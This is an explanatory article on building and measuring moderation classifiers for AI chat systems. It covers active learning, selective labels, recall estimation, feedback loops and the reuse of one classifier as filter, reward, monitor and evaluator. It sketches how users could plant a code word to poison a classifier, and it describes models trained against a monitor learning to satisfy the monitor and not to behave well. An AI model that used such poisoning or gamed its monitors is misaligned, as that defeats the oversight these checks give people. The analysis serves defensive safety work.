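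### When synthetic examples help and when they hurt

Markov and colleagues could find few public examples of self-harm or graphic violence, so they had GPT-3 write some. Their self-harm template specified the narrator, age, time, type of text and standard of spelling, all chosen at random. It might also require an unrelated word such as "camera" and forbid the phrase "self-harm", so that the classifier could not simply learn to look for that phrase. These texts gave the team enough data to train a first classifier and the annotators.

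For categories that still had too few examples after several rounds, the team showed the model real violations and asked it for similar texts. People labelled the results and checked them for bias. Adding these texts improved the classifier noticeably. Synthetic examples can also correct a known mistake, as the "[subject] is selfish" templates did for identity words. The Qwen team similarly paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that its guard model would not treat the word "make" as a warning sign.

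Adding a large amount of unchecked synthetic text made OpenAI's classifier worse. The team generated twice as many examples as it had in its labelled training set and labelled them automatically according to their prompts. If a prompt asked for harmful text, the result was labelled harmful, whatever the model had written. Earlier researchers had found such data helpful, but many had only a few real labels. Markov and colleagues suspect that errors in the synthetic labels did more damage in their case because the team already had a large set of good labels.

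Even carefully designed examples can improve a classifier on one category and worsen it on another. The 69,000 synthetic examples in the table raised AUPRC for hate and threatening hate, but lowered it for graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.093. A developer who looked only at the average across all categories would have missed that drop.

Harmful answers are harder to synthesise than harmful requests, because most chat models refuse to write them. The Qwen team therefore generated them with base models, which have had pre-training but no safety training. The team labelled the answers by a vote among several models, and this method reached an F1 above 0.9 on a small set labelled by people.

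### Newer ways to find difficult examples

OpenAI's current moderation model still comes from such a loop. In June 2026, OpenAI described a "continuous improvement loop" that combines active learning, expert labelling, targeted synthetic examples and real data with identifying details removed. The company did not say how many rounds it ran or what share of the data came from each source. Only about 5% of the training examples in the original paper were in languages other than English, whereas OpenAI says its latest update improved accuracy in forty languages.

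Researchers now use several models together to find uncertain cases. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, trained an ensemble on part of WildGuardMix, a public set of prompts labelled for harm. They ran it on the rest and sent human annotators the prompts with a predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. In the original dataset, 70.1% of these prompts were labelled adversarial, meaning written to disguise a request or confuse a classifier.

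These prompts were difficult for people too. The new labels matched the original ones for only 72% of the prompts. The annotators also disagreed among themselves, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If half the prompts are harmful, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.55 means that two annotators agree about 78% of the time. Uncertainty sampling sends annotators the cases on which their labels are least reliable. Some prompts score near 0.5 because the classifier needs more training, and more labels will help with these. Others score near 0.5 because the policy doesn't settle whether they are harmful, so they need a clearer policy.

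To get more from each label, Ferrao and colleagues asked annotators to write a sentence about what the user wanted, collecting 1,724 such annotations for 1,275 prompts. A model trained to state the user's intent before giving a verdict did clearly better than one trained on the verdicts alone. The best version was trained with reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its description matched the annotator's. It had the highest average F1 on five public benchmarks of all the systems tested, including much larger models. A few difficult examples with good explanations can therefore be very useful for training, at least when the model is already good at processing language.

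A developer can also search for examples that the classifier confidently gets wrong. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) generated several harmful answers to each harmful request, at different levels of severity. They trained a classifier on one answer per request and then ran it on the others, starting with the most severe. When the classifier judged one of these safe, they replaced the original answer in the training data with it, which made the data harder to classify without adding examples.

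Some of the answers the classifier called safe really were safe, because the models that wrote them did not always produce what the team wanted. Yin and colleagues therefore ran WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 on each new answer, and kept the original if all three classifiers judged the new one safe. This removes some bad examples, but it also discards any harmful new answer that all three miss.

One round of replacement raised the 8-billion-parameter classifier's average F1 on three public benchmarks from 82.1% to 84.1%. On the team's own test set, the share of harmful answers it detected rose from 75.9% to 79.2%. A 3-billion-parameter classifier gained less on the same two measures, 1.1 and 0.7 points. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a similar search, in which early versions of a guard model picked out the examples that were hardest to classify and human annotators labelled them.

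*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how a team at Google Ads looked for similar ads with opposite labels. A general language model first labeled the ads, for example as clickbait or harmless. The team then grouped the ads in each class by similarity, looked for places where groups from the two classes overlapped, and sent the closest pairs with opposite labels to experts. Choosing pairs from different overlaps also made the examples more varied, which uncertainty sampling alone does not guarantee.

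The team compared this method with training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. On an easier task, replacing those labels with about 400 expert-labelled examples raised a 3.25-billion-parameter model's agreement with experts from a kappa of 0.36 to 0.56. On a harder task, using about 250 expert-labelled examples raised it from 0.23 to 0.38. A 1.8-billion-parameter model did no better with the expert labels than with the crowd's.

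The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from choosing better examples, because the experts also gave better labels. Their kappa with one another was about 0.8, while the crowd's kappa with the experts was 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. About 40% of the expert-labelled ads were violations, compared with 5% of the crowd-labelled ones. The team also tested the models on ads selected by the same method, so the results describe difficult cases better than ordinary ones. Krause and Chang needed expert labels with a kappa above 0.8 to beat the crowd's labels reliably.

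### How flags change other parts of the system

A flag can also reveal a problem with the model that wrote the answer. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when tests or monitoring flag harmful outputs, the safety team can work with the training teams to update the reward models. The safety team can also change a deployed model's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. This change takes effect immediately, without the further training needed for a new reward model to have an effect.

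Labelled examples can also be useful before anyone retrains the classifier. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves labelled examples relevant to an ad and adds them to the prompt of the language model judging it. This lets Google start enforcing its policy against a new kind of violation within days.

### Rewriting the policy behind Fable 5's classifier

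More labels can't fix a classifier that correctly follows a policy that is too broad. Claude Fable 5's original biology classifier, which flagged almost every biology request, had this problem. An annotator applying that policy to a question about a blood test might well have confirmed the flag, and the next classifier would have learned to flag such questions too.

Anthropic therefore began by spending several weeks rewriting the constitution that defines what the classifier should flag. It described harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier and released it in August 2026. It needed new data because examples based on the old rules would have taught the classifier the old boundary. The company has not said whether it used any flagged conversations from Fable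 5's users.

Anthropic's reported 85% reduction covers all biology requests that the system passed to the weaker model, so it isn't quite the same as a reduction in false alarms. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 requests, 950 of them harmless, and the new one flags 150. If the new classifier still catches the other 50, false alarms have fallen from 950 to 100, or by 89%. If it catches only 20 of them, false alarms have fallen to 130, but the overall reduction is still 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish a miss rate.

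## How can the retraining loop hide a classifier's own misses?

To find out how much a classifier misses, people have to read messages that it scored as safe. If they label only the messages it flags or gives a borderline score, a violation with a very low score never gets a label. That violation is then missing from the next training set, so the new classifier can't learn from it, and from the test set, so measured recall is higher than real recall.

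Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, uses the example of a lender whose records showed whether approved applicants had repaid their loans, but not whether rejected applicants would have. D'Amour could therefore check an AI system's decisions where it was stricter than the loan officers, but not where it was more lenient. Doctors have a similar problem when they order a definitive test mainly for patients they suspect of having a disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have long studied this as "verification bias".

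Moderation is easier than lending in one respect. A refused loan is never made, so no one can see whether it would have been repaid, but someone can usually label an unflagged message if the developer has kept it.

In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) studied Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation decisions. They read 1,000 posts that Bluesky's default service had labelled as harmful and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. In a random sample of another 1,000 posts, they found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as the service had, which puts its recall at about 22%. Anyone who checked only the labelled posts would have thought the service was working well. The recall figure is less certain than the agreement figure because it rests only on the harmful posts in the random sample. The service also combines classifiers with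 human reviewers, so not all the misses come from the classifiers.

### Estimating recall from two samples

Suppose a classifier scores 1,000,000 messages and flags 10,000 of them. People label 1,000 random messages from each side of the threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Labelled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful among those labelled | 300 | 1 |
| Messages that each label represents | 10 | 990 |
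| Estimated harmful messages | 3,000 | 990 |

The classifier caught about 3,000 harmful messages and missed about 990, so its recall is 3,000 / 3,990, or about 75%. Pooling the labels without weighting them would give 301 harmful messages in 2,000, which puts prevalence at 15% instead of 0.4% and recall at 300 / 301, or 99.7%. If people had labelled only flagged messages, measured recall would be 100% however many harmful messages the classifier missed.

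But the 75% recall estimate depends on a single message. One harmful message in a sample of 1,000 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 25 to 5,500 misses among the 990,000, or a recall of 35% to 99%. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a new sample of the same size has a 37% chance of containing no harmful messages. The estimated recall would then be 100%, although the real figure could plausibly be as low as 50%.

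Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many labels a better estimate needs. If p is the share of unflagged messages that are harmful, and e is the relative error the developer will accept, then

labels needed ≈ (1.96 / e)² × (1 − p) / p

Estimating a rate of 1% to within 20% of its value takes about 9,500 random labels, and a rate of 0.1% takes about 96,000. With that precision, the estimated recall in the example would be between about 72% and 79%. At the rates Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's user prompts, the same precision would take about 240,000 labels for self-harm and 565,000 for threatening hate. Estimating misses would take even more, because violations are rarer among unflagged messages than in traffic as a whole. OpenAI's team labelled about 2,000 items per round in its selection experiment.

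Stratified sampling reduces the number of labels needed. The developer sorts the unflagged messages into groups by a classifier's score, labels a random sample from each group and weights the results by group size. The most efficient plan makes the number of labels in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its labels. If 800 of the 990 misses were among the 90,000 most suspicious unflagged messages, about 45,000 labels would be enough instead of 96,000. About 60% of those labels would still have to go to the 900,000 messages that looked safest to the classifier, because misses are so rare among them. A poor classifier makes this method less efficient, but doesn't bias the estimate as long as people do the labelling.

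Wei and colleagues tried it on personal attacks in six Reddit communities, where it cut the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. They estimated that moderation had removed at most about 10% of the attacks in r/politics and 84% in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits because they couldn't see the removed comments and assumed every removal was correct.

Labelling errors also matter much more when violations are rare. A labeller who wrongly marks one harmless message in 1,000 will, on average, produce one false "miss" in a sample of 1,000. That is as many as the example found, so the estimate of 75% could have come from a classifier that missed nothing. Pinterest's *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* gives a standard correction. If the labeller has recall r and false positive rate f, then

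true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

With r = 90% and f = 0.1%, a measured prevalence of 0.19% becomes 0.1% after correction. The correction depends on accurate estimates of r and f, and an f this small is difficult to measure. A simpler precaution is to have an expert check every apparent miss, since there will be few of them.

### When to weight the labels

The 10 and 990 in the table are inverse sampling probabilities. A flagged message had a 1 in 10 chance of getting a label and an unflagged one a 1 in 990 chance, so each label counts for that many messages. In active learning, the chances change with every choice, because a chosen item leaves the pool and its label can affect what the developer chooses next. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out weights for this case. If people label M items from a pool of N, and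 the m-th item had a probability q of being the next choice, its weight is

1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

When every remaining item is equally likely to be picked, q is 1 / (N − m + 1) and the weight is exactly 1. In a large pool with few labels, an item that was ten times as likely as average to be picked gets a weight of about 0.1.

These weights give an unbiased estimate of a classifier's average loss, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend them for testing a finished model. In training, the weights helped a simple linear model, which has to fit one line to all the data and is easily skewed by too many unusual points, but they made small neural networks slightly worse at recognising handwritten digits. Active learning picks difficult examples, which makes a model's average loss look too high, while overfitting makes the loss on the training data look too low. In the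 neural networks these two biases partly cancelled out, so correcting only the first made performance worse.

Those networks had about 80,000 parameters and learned from a few dozen images, so the experiment can't show what weighting would do to a large moderation classifier. But the example suggests two problems with weighting. The one harmful message from the unflagged sample would carry a quarter of the weight on harmful examples, and a neural network could memorise it. Weighting would also bring the harmful share of the training data back down to 0.4%, undoing much of the benefit of active learning. A developer can avoid both problems by training on unweighted labels and using the weights only to measure the result.

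### Messages with no chance of a label

Weighting fails if some messages could never have been chosen for labeling. Farquhar and colleagues show that the estimate then omits those messages' contribution to the loss, however many other labels the developer collects. A developer who chooses only the items that score closest to 0.5, or only those above a threshold, would never choose a violation that scores 0.01. In OpenAI's loop, only the random route could reach such a violation.

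*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual statistical corrections assume every case has some chance of being labelled. This is rarely reasonable when human decisions determine which outcomes become known, because cases that look easy to the people deciding may never enter the data. To get a single estimate, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes, among other things, "strict overlap", which means every kind of case has at least a minimum chance of being labelled. Without such assumptions, a developer may only be able to give a range. If nobody had labelled any of the 990,000 unflagged messages, the recall in the example could be anything from 0.3% to 100%.

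As a remedy, Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking messages to label at random a small fraction of the time. The fraction has to be large enough to be useful. If only 100 of 2,000 labels are random picks from a million messages, a low-scoring message has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen. Finding one violation among the low-scoring picks would add about 10,000 to the estimated number of misses, and finding none would add nothing.

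Pinterest samples continuously and on a much larger scale. An item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by the sum of its risk score and a small constant, so even the safest-looking item has some chance if anyone has viewed it. A language model labels between 10,000 and 100,000 of the sampled items a day for each policy. Using risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times compared with sampling by views alone. In a simulation, it also narrowed the range of uncertainty by 46%. Relying on the scores much more heavily made the range almost three times as wide again, because a few low-scoring items carried very large weights.

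### How a small difference can grow

Repeated rounds can make selective labelling worse. Suppose a team divides its labelling between two languages according to how many violations it has already found in each. If it labels more examples in one language, it will find more violations there, and will then label still more in that language.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this process for police patrols. In its model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, with a probability based on the crimes recorded so far, and records only crimes seen on the visit. If the chance of finding a crime is 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually visits only the second. If the rates are equal, the patrols settle at a random split that depends on the initial records, and the system never detects that the areas are the same.

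Reports from residents help because they don't depend on where the officer goes. If reports and patrol records have equal weight and the reports are accurate, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first area about 46% of the patrols instead of the correct 48%. User reports could help moderation in the same way, but people rarely report harmful content they asked for.

The team's remedy, a form of inverse-probability weighting, is to discard records in proportion to patrols. If one of two areas gets 90% of the patrols, the system drops 90% of the records of crimes found there and 10% of those from the other area. The two areas then contribute equally if their crime rates are equal.

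Ensign and colleagues tested their argument with simulations based on data from Oakland, California, and their result may not apply to moderation. For example, OpenAI's random route should work against a runaway loop because it doesn't depend on what was found before.

### How blocking and bans change the next sample

A classifier can also change what people send. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models that affect the data on which developers later retrain them. If D(θ) is the data that appears when a model with parameters θ is in use, retraining repeatedly chooses

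θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

Repeated retraining can settle on a model that further retraining doesn't change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this happens when the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with one lowest point) and the data changes little enough when the model changes. Neural networks generally don't meet the condition on the loss function. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to any online learning method whose average loss is, in the long run, no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

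Retraining can settle on a model that isn't the best one. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the bias of a coin depends partly on the model's own prediction. If μ is the strength of the real signal and ε the strength of the prediction's influence, retraining settles at μ / (1 − ε), but the error is lowest at μ / (1 − 2ε). With both set to 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33. A moderation classifier that hardly changes from one round to the next may likewise have poor recall. If people label only what it flags, and users have switched to wording it never flags, nothing in the new data will make it change.

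Suppose that, in the earlier example, the company bans the people who sent half of the 3,000 harmful messages the classifier caught. If they leave for good, the next million messages will contain about 1,500 violations that the classifier catches and 990 that it misses. Its recall falls from 75% to 60%, although the classifier hasn't changed. If they instead open new accounts and disguise their requests, the classifier will catch 1,500 violations and miss 2,490, a recall of 38%. In both cases the number of confirmed violations among flagged messages halves, so the company might conclude that the bans worked equally well. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages would contain about 10 violations in the first case and 25 in the second.

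Blocking also removes some of the evidence about false alarms. When a classifier stops a request, the model never writes an answer, so nobody can check whether it would have been harmful. For some requests, a developer could generate the answer offline and label it without sending it to the user.

A developer can measure how enforcement changes behaviour by having a classifier score a random group of users without acting on the scores, then comparing their later traffic with everyone else's. Comparing traffic before and after a launch is less reliable, because elections, wars and other news also change what people write about. Anthropic's background trial in December 2025 showed that scoring without blocking is practical on live traffic, but a company can hardly turn off protection against biological weapons for an experiment.

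Evidence on this from chatbots is weak. Perdomo and colleagues used a real dataset but simulated people's responses to the model. Anthropic's count of banned accounts doesn't show how many of the banned users stopped, reworded their requests or came back under another name.

### When the old classifier supplies the labels

A developer can get millions of free labels by treating everything the current classifier passes as harmless and everything it blocks as harmful. Desai warns in the slides *Human-in-the-loop ML systems for platform integrity* that such automatic labels are noisy. In the example, 7,000 of the 10,000 flagged messages would be wrongly labeled harmful. The 990 misses would do different damage by teaching the next classifier that those violations are safe.

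Automatic labels can also make a better classifier look worse. Suppose an old and a new classifier each flag 10,000 messages. The new one catches 2,700 of the 3,000 violations that the old one caught, and 600 of the 990 that the old one missed. People have labelled every message that the old classifier flagged, and every other message is automatically labelled harmless.

| | Old classifier | New classifier |
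|---|---|---|
| Measured precision | 30% | 27% |
| Real precision | 30% | 33% |
| Measured recall | 100% | 90% |
| Real recall | 75% | 83% |

The developer would reject the new classifier even though it is better on both measures. Desai proposes having people label a sample of the messages that only the new classifier flags. That would reveal most of its advantage, but not the 390 violations that both classifiers miss. Those could show up only in a sample of messages that neither classifier flags.

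A stronger model can supply better labels than the old classifier, but the new classifier will still learn the stronger model's mistakes, such as the toxic web pages that GPT-4o missed in Mendu and colleagues' test. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its policies. The company adopts a labelling model only after comparing its labels with the majority vote of three people, and still sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a "golden set" labelled by policy experts, which the company uses to test its labelling models.

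Markov and colleagues had people label the production traffic they added to their training data, so their experiments don't measure how errors would build up if each classifier labelled data for the next. Their closest result is that a large set of unchecked synthetic labels made their classifier worse. A developer who uses automatic labels can at least record where each label came from and keep the automatic ones out of the test set.

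### When users plant misleading data

People who know that a company retrains on its traffic can try to influence what the next classifier learns, most simply by filing false reports. Wei and colleagues note that anyone can report content without a concrete reason, and possibly with malicious intent. If a company treated reports as labels, a coordinated group could teach its classifier that a harmless phrase was abusive. The company can avoid most of this danger by using reports only to choose what reviewers read, although false reports can still waste the reviewers' time.

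Planted text can mislead a classifier even when every label is correct. A group could put a code word into hundreds of harmless messages, wait for the classifier to learn to associate the word with safety, and then use the word in harmful requests. This might not take many examples, since 21 may have caused OpenAI's classifier to misclassify "all immigrants." as hate.

The rule for choosing what to label affects how easy this is. If someone sends 1,000 of the 500,000 messages in a round and 2,000 are labelled, random selection would pick about four of theirs. Uncertainty sampling could pick hundreds if the classifier scores all 1,000 close to 0.5. OpenAI's square-root weighting might help if it grouped messages by account, since 10,000 messages from one account would get a weight of 100. But the same messages spread evenly over 100 accounts would get a combined weight of 1,000, so a group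 would gain from opening more accounts.

Markov and colleagues didn't test their loop against users trying to corrupt it, so it is unclear how large the risk is for a system like OpenAI's. A developer can limit how many examples come from any one account or group of near-identical messages. It can also test each new classifier on a fixed set of older, expert-labelled examples that users could not have influenced, and investigate any category where the score suddenly drops. To catch a planted code word, the developer would also need to insert suspicious new phrases into known violations and check that the classifier still flags them.

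## What happens when the same classifier filters, rewards, monitors and evaluates?

Suppose a developer checks for harm three times, and each check misses 10% of violations. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of violations get past all three. If the checks all miss the same cases, 10% get past, and the second and third checks add nothing. Now suppose the checks share a blind spot that covers 5% of violations and make independent mistakes on the rest. Each check then misses about 5.3% of the other 95%, and the total that gets through is

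0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%

Almost all of this comes from the blind spot, so halving the blind spot would halve the total, while halving each check's other errors would hardly change it.

The calculation is a simplification, because no single item passes through all three checks. The classifier scores documents as a filter, answers written during training as a reward signal, and live conversations as a monitor. All three stages can still miss the same kind of violation, such as threats in slang that the classifier doesn't recognise. The filter leaves those threats in the corpus, the reward doesn't penalise them, and the monitor lets them through. The calculation overstates the danger if the model seldom writes such threats anyway, and understates it if training makes them more common.

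For two checks that judge the same item, with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If both miss 10%, a correlation of 0.5 raises the share that gets past both from 1% to 5.5%. As Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out, people who recommend stacking safeguards usually assume that the errors are independent, without measuring them.

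### Do different models miss the same things?

A developer who uses one classifier to filter, reward, monitor and evaluate gets the same blind spots in all four. How much a second classifier would help depends on how many of the first one's misses it shares, and there is little direct evidence on this for guard models.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) had three guard models judge the same answers to harmful questions. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard agreed with a kappa of 0.66, and each agreed less with Google's ShieldGemma, at 0.47 and 0.48. These figures show that the guards aren't interchangeable, but not how many misses they share, since two guards also agree when both are right and can disagree because their policies differ.

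*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested guard models and general-purpose language models on the same items from seven public safety datasets. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. From these rates alone, the share of harmful items that both missed could be anywhere from 0% to 34.5%, and would be about 17% if their errors were independent. Hu released every model's verdict on every item, so other researchers could work out the real overlap.

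The general-purpose models in Hu's test often erred in opposite directions. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones. These two models can't share many misses, but only because Llama-3.1-8B flags nearly everything. A developer comparing two classifiers should therefore first set their thresholds to give similar false positive rates.

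Some weaknesses seem to be common to many guards. In tests on policies from Instagram, *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports an average F1 across all the guards of 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, which is so low that most of the guards must have done badly. It attributes such gaps to risks that developers have neglected. Feng and colleagues found that several guard families treat refusal wording as a sign of safety, and that guards trained on more varied safe answers do this less.

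Researchers have measured shared errors more thoroughly on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guesses. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

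These percentages don't carry over directly to moderation. Two classifiers that wrongly call the same message safe have always given the same wrong answer, so the relevant figure is how often they are wrong about the same message. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compare how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy, a measure that also works for yes-or-no verdicts. They also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable, so replacing two weak classifiers with two strong ones could reduce misses but make a larger share of them common to both.

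The overlap varies by task. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five language models searched computer logs for signs of an attack, and most false alarms were each raised by only one or two of the models. On raw logs, only one of the 37 distinct false alarms came from more than one model. But a blind spot consists of misses, and the paper gives no comparable count of those, because a model that misses an attack often leaves nothing specific to compare.

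### When the training signal is also the test

A developer who trains and then evaluates a model with the same classifier no longer has an independent measure of harm. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful, and the classifier flags nine in ten of these and flags no harmless ones. Training then removes nearly everything the classifier can detect. The table shows two possible results, as shares of all answers.

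| | Before training | After, if missed harm stays level | After, if missed harm triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful and missed | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| All harmful answers | 10% | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| Classifier's recall | 90% | 9% | 3% |

Training makes the model safer in both cases. Harm falls by 89% in one and 69% in the other, but the classifier measures a 99% drop in both. The classifier would also make a poor monitor for this model, because it now catches fewer than one in ten of the harmful answers the model still writes. Its recall on an old test set would still be 90%, because the classifier itself hasn't changed.

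More generally, training a model against a monitor can teach it to satisfy the monitor instead of behaving well.

An early study, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), compared automatic scores with human judgement after this kind of training. The team trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective API. The strictest filter removed 78% of the documents. The team then used Perspective to score 25 continuations of each prompt. For non-toxic prompts, the chance that at least one continuation scored above 0.5 fell from 44% to 17%. It fell to 1% when the team also filtered the output with a separate classifier.

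People then rated 300 continuations from each version of the model. Their average toxicity ratings also fell, broadly in line with Perspective's, so the methods had reduced toxicity. But after the strongest interventions, most of the continuations that Perspective rated as probably toxic were false alarms. Of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

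The classifier's precision fell partly because toxic text had become rarer. Welbl and colleagues doubted that lowering the toxicity scores further would make the text less toxic, and warned that it might only worsen the side effects. For example, a developer who kept lowering the scores could end up training the model to avoid the word "gay".

The scores could also mislead comparisons between groups. Perspective gave a high score to at least one of the most strictly filtered model's continuations for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of those in white-aligned English. Human raters found no clear difference between the two groups, though they judged only 100 samples from each.

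In this study, Perspective overstated the toxicity that remained. A classifier with a blind spot would instead understate the remaining toxicity, as in the table, and only people or a sufficiently different classifier could reveal the blind spot.

The Qwen team evaluated the model it had trained with Qwen3Guard using other judges, to avoid what the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls "metric hack". The term means getting a good score without the improvement that the score is supposed to measure.

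The stricter of the team's two judges wasn't fully independent, though. It was a version of Qwen3-235B, and the team had also used a Qwen3-235B model, among others, to label Qwen3Guard's training data. The judge may therefore share some of the guard's mistakes, although its stricter verdicts show that a related judge isn't always lenient.

In other tests, judges do tend to be lenient towards related models. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions without access to the correct answers. Even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, since a judge is unlikely to mark down a mistake it would make itself. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice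 version of the test (51% against 41%).

### How optimisation makes a reward less reliable

Researchers have studied the same problem in reward models, which predict how much people would like an answer. Collecting new human ratings throughout training would be expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled the training data for smaller "proxy" reward models. The researchers then optimised a language model's answers to score highly on a proxy and tracked how both the proxy and the gold model scored them.

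One way to optimise is best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score starts at 0, peaks when d = α / 2β and is back to 0 when d = α / β. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only the proxy can't see when to stop. Larger language models scored better overall, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same.

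A better proxy helps reduce overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that combining several reward models helps, and notes that larger proxies and more training data can too. The benefit of more data may grow slowly, however. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) increased the number of labelled comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and found that a curve based on √(log M) fitted the results well. Over that 500-fold increase, √(log M) grows by only about 40%.

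A moderation classifier has an advantage over these reward models if the reward is a yes-or-no verdict, because training has little left to exploit once every answer passes. People can nearly always prefer one answer to another, but no answer can do better than "not flagged". A continuous score lacks this advantage. With either reward, a harmful answer that the classifier misses gets as much reward as a good one.

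### How filtering can weaken the next classifier

If a company uses a moderation classifier to filter a language model's training data and then builds its next classifier on that model, the new classifier may start with less knowledge of the material it has to recognise. It might then miss more harmful text. When it filters the next training corpus, it might also let more of that text through, which would help restore the lost knowledge in models trained on that corpus.

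Researchers have tested the first step of this loop. Besides the loss that Longpre and colleagues found after toxicity filtering, Welbl and colleagues found what they called a modest drop when they trained a simple toxicity classifier on their models' internal representations. Its F1 was 0.78 with the ordinary model and 0.73 with the most heavily filtered one, for which more than three-quarters of the corpus had been removed.

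The 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues gives another estimate of the effect's size. They trained a linear classifier on each part of the model that handles attention, using 8,960 texts labelled by people. When 4chan made up 25% of the model's training data, the classifiers were on average 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than with no 4chan data. The average understates the practical effect, because a developer would use the best classifiers, and the model trained on 4chan had a larger number of highly accurate ones.

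These experiments suggest a real but fairly small effect for toxic language. None of them repeated the loop several times, with each new classifier filtering the training data for the model on which the next classifier is built. They also used small models. A company with a large set of labelled production traffic might recover most of the loss by fine-tuning on it.

The effect could matter more for a probe like the one Anthropic uses as its first check, because a probe reads the activations of the deployed model itself. If filtering leaves that model with a poor representation of some kind of harm, the developer can't fix that by starting from a different base model. The experiments covered toxic language, so they don't show whether filtering out dangerous biology would weaken a probe for biological weapons.

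### Why a developer might still reuse one classifier

The strongest reason to use one classifier for all four jobs is that they then follow the same policy. Guard models follow different policies, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how much their scores vary between test sets as a result. WildGuard had an F1 of 89.4% on the public safety set Aegis but 72.1% on OpenAI's moderation set, which has a more permissive policy. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scored 70.3% on Aegis and 82.1% on OpenAI's set. A developer who rewarded answers with a permissive guard and monitored them with a strict one would train the model to write answers that the monitor then blocked.

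Reuse also costs less. The developer needs one set of labelling instructions and one team to maintain the classifier, and each correction can benefit every stage. Live monitoring helps with the other jobs because it shows how people use a system and how they evade its classifiers, as *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes. Many developers and researchers already give guard models several roles. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes them as live filters that also help researchers score attacks, analyse post-training and measure refusals.

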